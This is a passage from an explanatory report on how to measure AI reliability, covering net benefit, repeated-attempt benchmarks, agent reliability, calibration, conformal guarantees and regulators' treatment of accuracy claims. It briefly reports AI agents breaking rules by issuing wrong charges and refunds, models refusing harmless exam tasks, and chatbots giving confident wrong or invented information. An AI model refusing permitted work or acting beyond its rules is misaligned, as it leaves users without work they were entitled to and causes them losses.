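| Conservative surgery for everyone | 434 | 0 | 51% | 0 |

The invented model is exactly as accurate as ADNEX, yet patients would be better off if surgeons ignored the invented model and gave everyone advanced surgery. ADNEX beats that policy by 0.014, which is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary surgery. The accuracy figures, 79 percent for ADNEX and 49 percent for the policy, make this advantage look much larger than it is.

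Net benefit is expected loss in another unit. If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 9 and an unnecessary operation as a loss of 1, the expected loss per woman is 0.385 with ADNEX and 0.515 with advanced surgery for everyone. Dividing the loss by 9 and subtracting the result from the prevalence gives the net benefit.

Accuracy can fall when a model improves. ADNEX had underestimated the risk of cancer in these women, so Van Calster and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to match the observed rates. At the same threshold, the corrected model found more of the cancers and raised more false alarms. Accuracy fell, though net benefit did not, because accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer. The review calls accuracy "improper" at this threshold because a model with correct probabilities can score worse than one with incorrect ones. *Evaluation of performance measures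 in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version, reaches the same conclusion about every measure that only counts correct and incorrect classifications, except at special thresholds such as 50 percent.

People disagree about how to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary operations. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5 percent, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40 percent, which means accepting 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot net benefit across the whole range. ADNEX did better at every threshold in that range than treating everyone or treating no one, so clinicians could agree to use the model without agreeing on how to weigh the two errors.

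A chatbot that writes letters and plans holidays has no such range, because the relative harm of different errors varies from task to task. Users could state in the prompt how bad each error would be, but the model may not act on this. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts said how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, in one of three phrasings. A model that used this information would call more patients high-risk as the stated harm of missed cases rose, and fewer as the stated harm of false alarms rose. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed both of the researchers' tests for this pattern. The largest model was Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, and newer models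 may do better.

### Errors that users miss

The cost of an error also depends on whether anyone notices it in time. Code that refuses to run wastes a few minutes, whereas code that silently adds up the wrong column can corrupt a year's accounts. If users notice a share v of the errors, the average cost of an error is

v · (cost if noticed) + (1 − v) · (cost if missed)

Suppose an abstention or a noticed error counts as 1 unit of harm, and a missed error counts as 10. System B's 100 wrong answers would then add up to 190 units if users noticed 90 of them, and 910 if they noticed only 10.

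People often miss errors in text that looks finished. Pan and colleagues cite a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained an invented court quotation and references to works that do not exist. They also cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. None of these errors would have been obvious to someone without another source to check. A link to a source may not help either, since the pages linked from many AI Overviews did not fully support them.

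Expertise does not fully protect people from a model's errors. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Qazi and others in which physicians frequently missed errors in a language model's output and made less accurate diagnoses as a result. They also cite a study by Ramaswamy and others, which found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52 percent of emergencies described in test cases. A patient who receives such advice knows less medicine than those physicians and may not seek a second opinion. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 gives two reasons why people follow incorrect automated advice: they overlook signs of error, or they believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

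### Humanity's First Exam

Accuracy from one attempt per question cannot show whether a model would succeed again. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 18 models tested on simple tasks in November 2026. In one task, models are given a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that aren't steaming.

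The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of an original prompt and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture but require the same skill. Every model attempted every prompt six times, without tools such as web search. The researchers used these six attempts to estimate pass^4, the chance that four attempts would all succeed. For example, if five of the six were right, pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt, is 83 percent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four attempts avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33 percent. Multiplying the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family gives the chance of succeeding on all 16 attempts.

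The table's last column shows what that chance would be if every attempt at every prompt succeeded independently with the same probability.

| Model | One attempt | All 4 attempts at a prompt | All 16 attempts at a family | 16 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
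| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are 6.6 points apart on one attempt and 29.4 points apart on 16. Some widening is inevitable, because one failure in 16 makes the whole family count as failed. But both models did far better than they would have if their errors were independent. At 97.8 percent per attempt, the chance of 16 successes would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 percent, but the observed rate was 92.4 percent. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, leaving more families with none.

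Failures cluster mostly within single prompts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's four attempts at a prompt were independent, all four would succeed about 91.5 percent of the time, but the observed figure was 97.5 percent. Failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. If results on the four prompts were independent, the model would get all 16 attempts right in 90.4 percent of families (0.975⁴), which is close to the actual figure. Among the 12 best models, between 61 and 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

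### Consistent and intermittent failures

On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score on 16 attempts came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from prompts that it got right only some of the time. The proportions differ between models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9 percent chance of at least one success in four attempts at a prompt and a 97.5 percent chance of four successes, so almost all its failures were consistent. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, the two figures were 85.4 and 60.9 percent.

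Consistent and intermittent failures call for different precautions. Suppose that two systems each answer 90 percent of 1,000 queries correctly and that, as in the first example, each wrong answer counts as a loss of 10. One system always fails on the same 100 queries, and the other has a 10 percent chance of failing each time it is asked any query. A user asks each question twice and, if the answers disagree, passes it to a colleague, which counts as a loss of 1. The intermittent system will be right once and wrong once on about 180 queries and wrong twice on about 10, so the loss is at most about 180 + 100 = 280. The consistent system gives the same wrong answer both times, so asking twice catches none of its errors and the loss stays at 1,000. But if the user knew which 100 queries it fails on, passing those to the colleague would reduce the loss to 100.

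Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. Their evidence is that nearly every model solved at least one prompt in nearly every family on at least one of 16 attempts. That is a generous definition of ability, since a model can meet it while failing three of a family's four prompts every time. Half of the shortfall comes from prompts that a model gets wrong six times out of six, which look more like tasks it cannot do.

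Setting a model to reason for longer raised its score on 16 attempts much more than its accuracy. Between low and the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy rose from 94.9 to 97.8 percent, while its score on 16 attempts rose from 74.3 to 92.4 percent. The gain was mostly on text. For Gemini 4 Carbon, more effort raised the 16-attempt score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. About 73 percent of wrong answers were errors in reading images, such as miscounts.

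The exam's scores also combine different kinds of failure. Of the 5,823 failed attempts, 95 percent were wrong answers, 3 percent were refusals, and most of the rest ran out of space before reaching an answer. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of attempts, and without those refusals and its few unfinished answers, its score on 16 attempts would have been 67.4 percent instead of 63.0. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the tasks are harmless. That is reasonable here, but it gives little indication of how much a refusal would matter elsewhere.

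Models also differed in how visible their mistakes were. An AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 percent of the failures it examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but ranked the three companies in the same order. Nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right, so the figures do not show that hedging is a useful warning.

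### What the exam scores do not measure

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent, but it probably fails fewer than 2.2 percent of simple everyday requests, because the researchers selected prompts that models had failed. Like OpenAI with SimpleQA, they kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. They applied a similar rule to the variants, using seven models. The exam cannot show how much lower everyday failure rates on simple tasks are. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not chosen to target those particular models, though they may still share weaknesses with their predecessors.

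People also made mistakes. Four people attempted each original prompt without a calculator or other aids, and they were right 90.8 percent of the time on the prompts in the final exam. The 12 best models all scored higher than that over the whole exam, even though the researchers had kept only prompts that at least three of the four people solved. None of these people attempted the variants or repeated a prompt, so it is unknown how many families a person would get right 16 times out of 16. The exam shows that models fail on some tasks that most people find easy, but it doesn't show that models are less reliable than people overall.

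### The Princeton study of AI agents

Inconsistency can do more damage when a model acts as an agent, because an agent carries out a task in many steps and can change things along the way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators care about how a system fails as well as how often. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with twelve metrics in four dimensions.

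| Dimension | Metrics | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and use of resources | Agents often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but some were sensitive to rewording |
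| Predictability | Calibration, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, and a score that combines the two | Calibration improved, but on one benchmark newer models were no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

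The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers.

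The paper's main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

Part of the lag may come from how the researchers measure consistency. For a task with success rate p, their score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs gets 1, the same as one that succeeds every time, while an agent that succeeds on three of five gets 0.04. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it most of the time therefore scores lower on consistency, though few users would prefer the older model. The formula separates reliability from ability, as intended, but it also means that consistency can stay flat while models improve. The overall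 reliability score averages such metrics with others on different scales, so a ten-point gain in reliability is not equivalent to a ten-point gain in accuracy.

The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Results from Humanity's First Exam suggest that consistency on short tasks has since improved quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 attempts right in 49.7 percent of families and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73.7 percent, while accuracy rose from 85.7 to 93.4 percent. The exam does not involve tools or long tasks, so agents may have improved less.

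Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a user needs depends on whether a person reviews the work. An assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds on its own.

### Rewording and changes from day to day

Two users with the same question seldom use the same words. To measure how much wording matters, the Princeton researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording. Newer models generally did somewhat better, but many still lost accuracy. The researchers found it odd that models could cope with a failed tool yet do worse when an instruction was reworded. Their ratio may understate the problem because it compares averages. If rewording makes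 an agent fail ten tasks it used to complete and complete ten it used to fail, accuracy stays the same even though the results of 20 tasks have changed.

Humanity's First Exam shows that a small change to a prompt can greatly change how often models fail it. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were failures. The other three prompts produced 11 failures combined. Variants can change a detail of the task as well as its wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing. Across the exam, the original prompts were about as hard as the variants, which suggests that models had not simply memorised the originals. An accuracy figure based on one version of each question would have depended on which version the writers chose.

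Answers can also change over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* assesses the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate throughout, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But in a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. Some chatbots also presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

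Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often answers change, and a change can have several causes. The chatbot may choose different words at random, its web search may return different pages, or the company may have updated the model. Running a benchmark several times in one afternoon would reveal the random variation but probably not the other two. A correct answer can also become wrong without changing if the government raises a fee or moves a deadline.

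## Can a user tell which answers to trust?

A user deciding whether to act on an answer needs to know its conditional reliability, which in symbols is

P(Y = 1 | S = s)

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is whatever the user observes. A system's accuracy is the average of this quantity over everything users might observe, weighted by how often each observation occurs.

A user can observe the query, Z, and the system's confidence, C. P(Y = 1 | Z = z) is the system's accuracy on queries of kind z, and a user who has seen published results by kind knows it before asking anything. Confidence arrives with the answer and can differ between two queries of the same kind. The most informative quantity, P(Y = 1 | Z = z, C = c), uses both. LACE, Zhang and colleagues' method of estimating accuracy from few expert grades, uses confidence to make its estimate for a whole kind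 of query, such as all geometry questions, more precise. Accuracy on just the geometry questions where the model is confident is a different quantity and is usually higher.

### Confidence as a test for correctness

Suppose that a system is confident in 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. As a test of correctness, confidence then has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 60 percent. A confident answer multiplies the odds of being right by the positive likelihood ratio, 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25. An answer without confidence reduces the odds to a sixth of what they were (0.10 / 0.60).

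| Accuracy on this kind of query | Share of answers that are confident | Confident answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 98% | 76% |
| 50% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| 20% | 50% | 36% | 4% |

An unconfident answer to the easiest kind of question is more likely to be right than a confident answer to either of the harder kinds.

To help users, a developer could publish how often confident answers are right. If the test set held equal numbers of queries from the top two rows, the figure would be 86 percent. That would be correct for the test set as a whole, but 12 points too low for the easier queries and 16 points too high for the harder ones. No single figure could be right for both groups, even if the system were well calibrated on the test set.

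The table also uses the same rates, 90 and 40 percent, for every kind of query. The rates may differ between kinds, because confidence, like any other test, can show a spectrum effect. For example, a model may express low confidence when its arithmetic is wrong but not when it invents a court case.

### Calibration, discrimination and selective answering

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

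calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |average confidence in band b − accuracy in band b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. The result depends on how many bands the researchers choose. A low error is also compatible with useless confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that states 60 percent for every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration error is zero, yet it gives no hint of which answers are wrong.

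Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so a system that stated 99 percent for every right answer and 98 percent for every wrong one would score 1. It also doesn't measure accuracy. In the table above, AUROC is 0.75 in every row, although the share of confident answers that are right ranges from 36 to 98 percent.

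Calibration error and AUROC can both look good when a model's stated confidence adds nothing to what the user already knows. Suppose a model states 95 percent confidence on every easy query and 50 percent on every hard one, and is right exactly that often. If half the queries are easy and half are hard, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.78. Among the hard queries alone, the AUROC is 0.5, so a user who can recognise a hard query cannot use the stated confidence to tell which hard answers to trust.

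The Brier score is the average squared difference between a system's stated confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a system minimises its expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy, so readers cannot tell from a poor score alone which of them is weak.

A user who wants to rely only on the more confident answers needs a curve showing how the error rate changes with the share of queries answered. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on a quarter of questions and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer about 38, getting 36 right and 2 wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28 percent of its right answers, and only with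 an AUROC of 0.95 or more would it discard less than 5 percent. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

However, systems with similar AUROCs can have different curves. The system that is confident on 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones has a slightly better AUROC than the simulated model. But at the same 75 percent accuracy, 13 percent of its confident answers are wrong, and because it has only two levels of confidence, a user can't reduce that share by setting a stricter threshold. Recalibrating the confidence scores doesn't help either, because the curve depends only on how they rank the answers, as Sabbaghziarani and colleagues note in their brain MRI study. A curve, like an accuracy figure, also applies only to the mix of queries it was measured on.

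Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge than withhold answers. "I am uncertain" would mean that the model might well answer differently if asked again. Hedging keeps the correct answers that a strict threshold would discard, but users still have to decide what to do with hedged answers. It also cannot flag a mistake that the model makes every time. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

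### How well stated confidence works

Scale AI's leaderboard for the expert-level benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported calibration errors above 80 percent and accuracy below 10 percent when the exam came out. By August 2025 the top model had 25 percent accuracy and a 50 percent calibration error. Some of this overconfidence came from the choice of questions, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Even a model whose confidence was accurate on ordinary questions would look overconfident on a set of its own failures.

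Newer models do better, but the results still vary with the task. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured the stated confidence of four models on three sets of tasks.

| Model | Calibration error, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | AUROC, set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.117 | 0.314 | 0.391 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.076 | 0.222 | 0.159 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
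| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.087 | 0.256 | 0.316 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence is off by about 8 points on one set and 22 on another, so a buyer who saw only the better figure would trust the model too much elsewhere. Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. On the first set, one of the paper's own methods for estimating confidence cut the model's calibration error from 0.076 to 0.017 but raised its AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.82.

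A model can also be overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on puzzles about physical objects and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the nearly impossible questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence every time would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

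The benchmark's headline finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That finding is weak, because Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same Brier score, 0.103. The contrast between models of similar accuracy is more persuasive. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six models to read values from pictures of charts and tables.

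| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of 98 percent, which was about equal to GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but 14 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. That difference is large, though smaller ones would mean little because each model gave only 102 answers, to variants of 34 questions.

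On some tasks, a model's stated confidence is almost no guide to whether its answer is right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 percent of the time. Their accuracy stayed at about 20 percent whether they stated high or low confidence, and whether or not they judged the result predictable without running the experiment. Human experts were also right about 20 percent of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. A laboratory choosing which experiments to skip would therefore find the experts' predictions far more useful than those of an equally accurate model.

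A model's confidence can also be helpful even when it is badly wrong as a probability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were unclear or already solved left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled 9, with proofs or counterexamples checked by computer.

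| Forecast chance of success | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 the model would have received by stating 50 percent every time. Stating 10 percent every time would have scored about 0.09, but would not have helped anyone choose a problem. The actual forecasts did help, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75 percent, more than three times the rate for the rest. The AUROC was 0.71, but it is based on nine successes, several of which used related arguments. The model also made these forecasts before starting work, and a model may be better at judging a finished answer.

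### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal prediction replaces a confidence score with a guarantee. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In the simplest version, the doctor fits a prediction rule to some past patients and applies it to others whose outcomes are known. With 99 such patients, the doctor lists the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th. If that error is 7 points and the prediction for a new patient is a drop of 12, the doctor states a range of 5 to 19. As long as new patients come from the same population as the past ones, such ranges will contain the true outcome at least 95 percent of the time. This holds even if the prediction rule is poor, because its larger errors produce wider ranges.

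Researchers can apply the same idea to the claims in a language model's answer. They score each claim, use graded examples to set a threshold, and delete the claims that score below it, so that the remaining text has a chosen probability of being free of errors. The guarantee doesn't cover how useful that text will be, because even an empty answer satisfies it.

The 95 percent is an average over patients. If 4 percent of patients were under 25, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every one of them and still meet the guarantee, as long as they were right for 99 percent of everyone else. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns of the same problem with language models, where easy prompts may get more protection than promised and hard prompts less.

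Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for someone exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. If patients differ on a continuous scale, no past patient matches the new one exactly, and nothing rules out an abrupt change in outcomes at that point. A method can then keep the guarantee only by giving ranges whose expected length is infinite. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way.

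A weaker demand is 95 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. The doctor can meet it by using 99.5 percent ranges for everybody. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5 percent of its patients. But those ranges would be much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that without assumptions no method can do much better.

The proofs still allow guarantees for kinds of query chosen in advance. A law firm could grade examples of contract questions and tax questions separately and calculate a threshold for each. For a 95 percent guarantee, the method needs at least 19 graded examples of each kind, and many more for a stable result. The guarantee for tax questions would still hold only on average across easy and hard ones.

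Guarantees also depend on the graded examples resembling later queries. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested methods that delete doubtful claims and found that the guarantee frequently failed when the graded examples came from a different distribution than the queries. With one small model as the scorer, it failed on all three datasets. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing a model's temperature (how randomly it chooses words) or numerical precision could break the guarantee even on the same tasks. Both studies used small models, but the proof requires matching conditions for any model, and users of a hosted chatbot seldom know when its settings change.

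### Does difficulty predict error?

Users without a reliable confidence score may rely on their own sense of difficulty, trusting the system with easy questions and checking its answers to hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) examines this strategy by comparing older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models failed more often on tasks that people considered hard, but the larger, more heavily trained models still made errors on easy ones. They also often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question, and people checking the answers frequently missed the errors.

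The models in that study were of GPT-4's generation or older. In newer tests, how hard people find a question still predicts model error, but only loosely. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 18 percent of the puzzles where all three were wrong and 47 percent of those where all three were right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. A user who avoided giving the model any puzzle that people got wrong would therefore lose many right answers.

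A question's topic can matter more than its difficulty. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a set of French trivia questions, models averaged 60 percent on beginner questions, 52 percent on intermediate ones and 48 percent on expert ones. But on the six topics where models did worst, they stayed close to chance at every level, while five French speakers did steadily worse as the questions got harder. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, found that models struggled more than people with Japanese quiz questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry or were numbers. Users can see whether a question asks for a number, so this is a more practical warning sign than how difficult the question seems.

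The number of steps in a task is another visible sign of how reliable an answer is. Sánchez also tested six models on questions about a folder of financial documents, each requiring two to five linked look-ups. When the folder held only the relevant documents, every model answered all the two-step questions correctly, but accuracy on the five-step questions ranged from 55 to 86 percent. There were only eight two-step questions and seven five-step ones, each asked three times. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on the grading program.

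Asking a model how hard a question is does not reliably tell a user which answers to trust. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard students would find exam questions correlated at only 0.34 with the actual difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed more with each other than with the students, so asking a second model would help less than a user might expect.

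Users can learn where a model fails, but general lessons can mislead them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) taught people which kinds of questions a model tended to get right or wrong. This helped on some subjects, such as global facts. On questions about moral scenarios, people expected 16 failures before the lesson and 3 afterwards, possibly because they had learned that the model did well on sociology and thought the questions looked similar.

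Changing how the model words its answers may work better than teaching users. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy better than people's trust in the answers did. When the explanations were worded to reflect that confidence, the gap narrowed and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Such wording can help only as far as the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, so it would be almost no help on the *SciPredict* questions, where confidence barely predicts accuracy.

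### Gans's model of blind and informed users

Gans works out what it is worth to know where a system is reliable. In his model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and fills in the gaps by interpolation. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

d · (X − d) / X

which is zero at both ends, largest in the middle and X/6 on average. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 minus the error divided by q, where q is the largest error that the user can tolerate. Doing without the AI is worth 0.

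In the bridge example, the 2-metre and 8-metre spans average 5 metres, or 6.8 metres when weighted by distance. Suppose a user can tolerate an average gap of 6 metres, which makes q equal to 1. A benchmark that tested each span equally would give an average of 5, so the user would adopt the AI and be worse off. The table shows what three users would gain per task, on average.

| What the user can see | Share of tasks given to the AI | Average gain per task |
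|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | −0.13 |
| Which spans are short | 20% | +0.13 |
| The expected error at each point | 43% | +0.24 |

A user who cannot tell where the AI is likely to be wrong should not use it. A user who can recognise the short spans gains by using the same AI there, and one who can see the expected error at every point gains more by also using it near the ends of the long spans.

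When the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as a typical gap. Doubling the number of known points halves both average lengths, so the ratio stays at two. Gans gives this as a reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

Besides an even spread of tasks, the comparison with benchmarks assumes that a benchmark gives each gap about the same weight. Gans measured neither. If a share s of a user's tasks falls on long spans, the average gap that the user experiences is

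2 · (1 − s) + 8 · s = 2 + 6s

With an even spread, s is 80 percent. If s is 50 percent, the user's average accuracy matches the benchmark's, and if s is lower, the benchmark understates the accuracy the user gets. With a tolerance of 6, a user who can't tell which answers to trust should refuse the AI only if more than two-thirds of tasks fall on long spans.

Developers have good reason to gather data on the things people ask about most, which would push s down. But people may also turn to a chatbot for obscure questions they could not answer otherwise, which would push s up. Many benchmarks, including SimpleQA, deliberately collect questions that models have failed, the reverse of what Gans assumes. The published summaries of chatbot use sort conversations by purpose, not by how accurately the model answers questions on the subject, so they cannot show whether users meet weak spots more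 often than a benchmark suggests. That claim is therefore plausible for some users and probably false for others.

Seeing local reliability is valuable however tasks are spread, because a user who can decline the losing tasks and keep the rest can never do worse than one who must accept them all. But Gans assumes an informed user who sees the expected error exactly, while real users must rely on stated confidence or experience. He shows that learning from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

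Even a crude signal of confidence can be enough to make a system worth using. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as an abstention, a user should accept an answer only when it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. Take the system that is confident on 90 percent of its right answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. On queries where it is right 75 percent of the time, a user who can't see its confidence should refuse all its answers. But 87 percent of its confident answers are right, so a user who can see its confidence does better by accepting only those. The same is true wherever its accuracy is between 64 and 80 percent. Below 64 percent, even its confident answers are wrong too often to accept.

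## What do regulators already require of accuracy claims?

Buyers who cannot test a system have to rely on the seller's claims. US authorities can act against a seller whose accuracy figure is misleading or lacks evidence, and the European Union will soon require sellers of some AI systems to declare the systems' accuracy. Two US settlements, one over a text detector and the other over a tool that summarises hospital records, involved figures that buyers could not interpret from the advertisement alone.

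### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detection program could identify with 98.3 percent accuracy whether text came from a person or from an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It also said that the program was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The program marked sentences red, orange or green according to how likely they were to be AI-written. Workado's customers were mainly marketers, advertisers, students and other writers, and unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024.

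The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, alleged that Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the program. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture of the two, and published the results.

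| Text in the test | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, human and AI-written | Accuracy | 98.3% |
| Non-academic, human and AI-written | Accuracy, best result | 74.5% |
| Non-academic, AI-written only | Share recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

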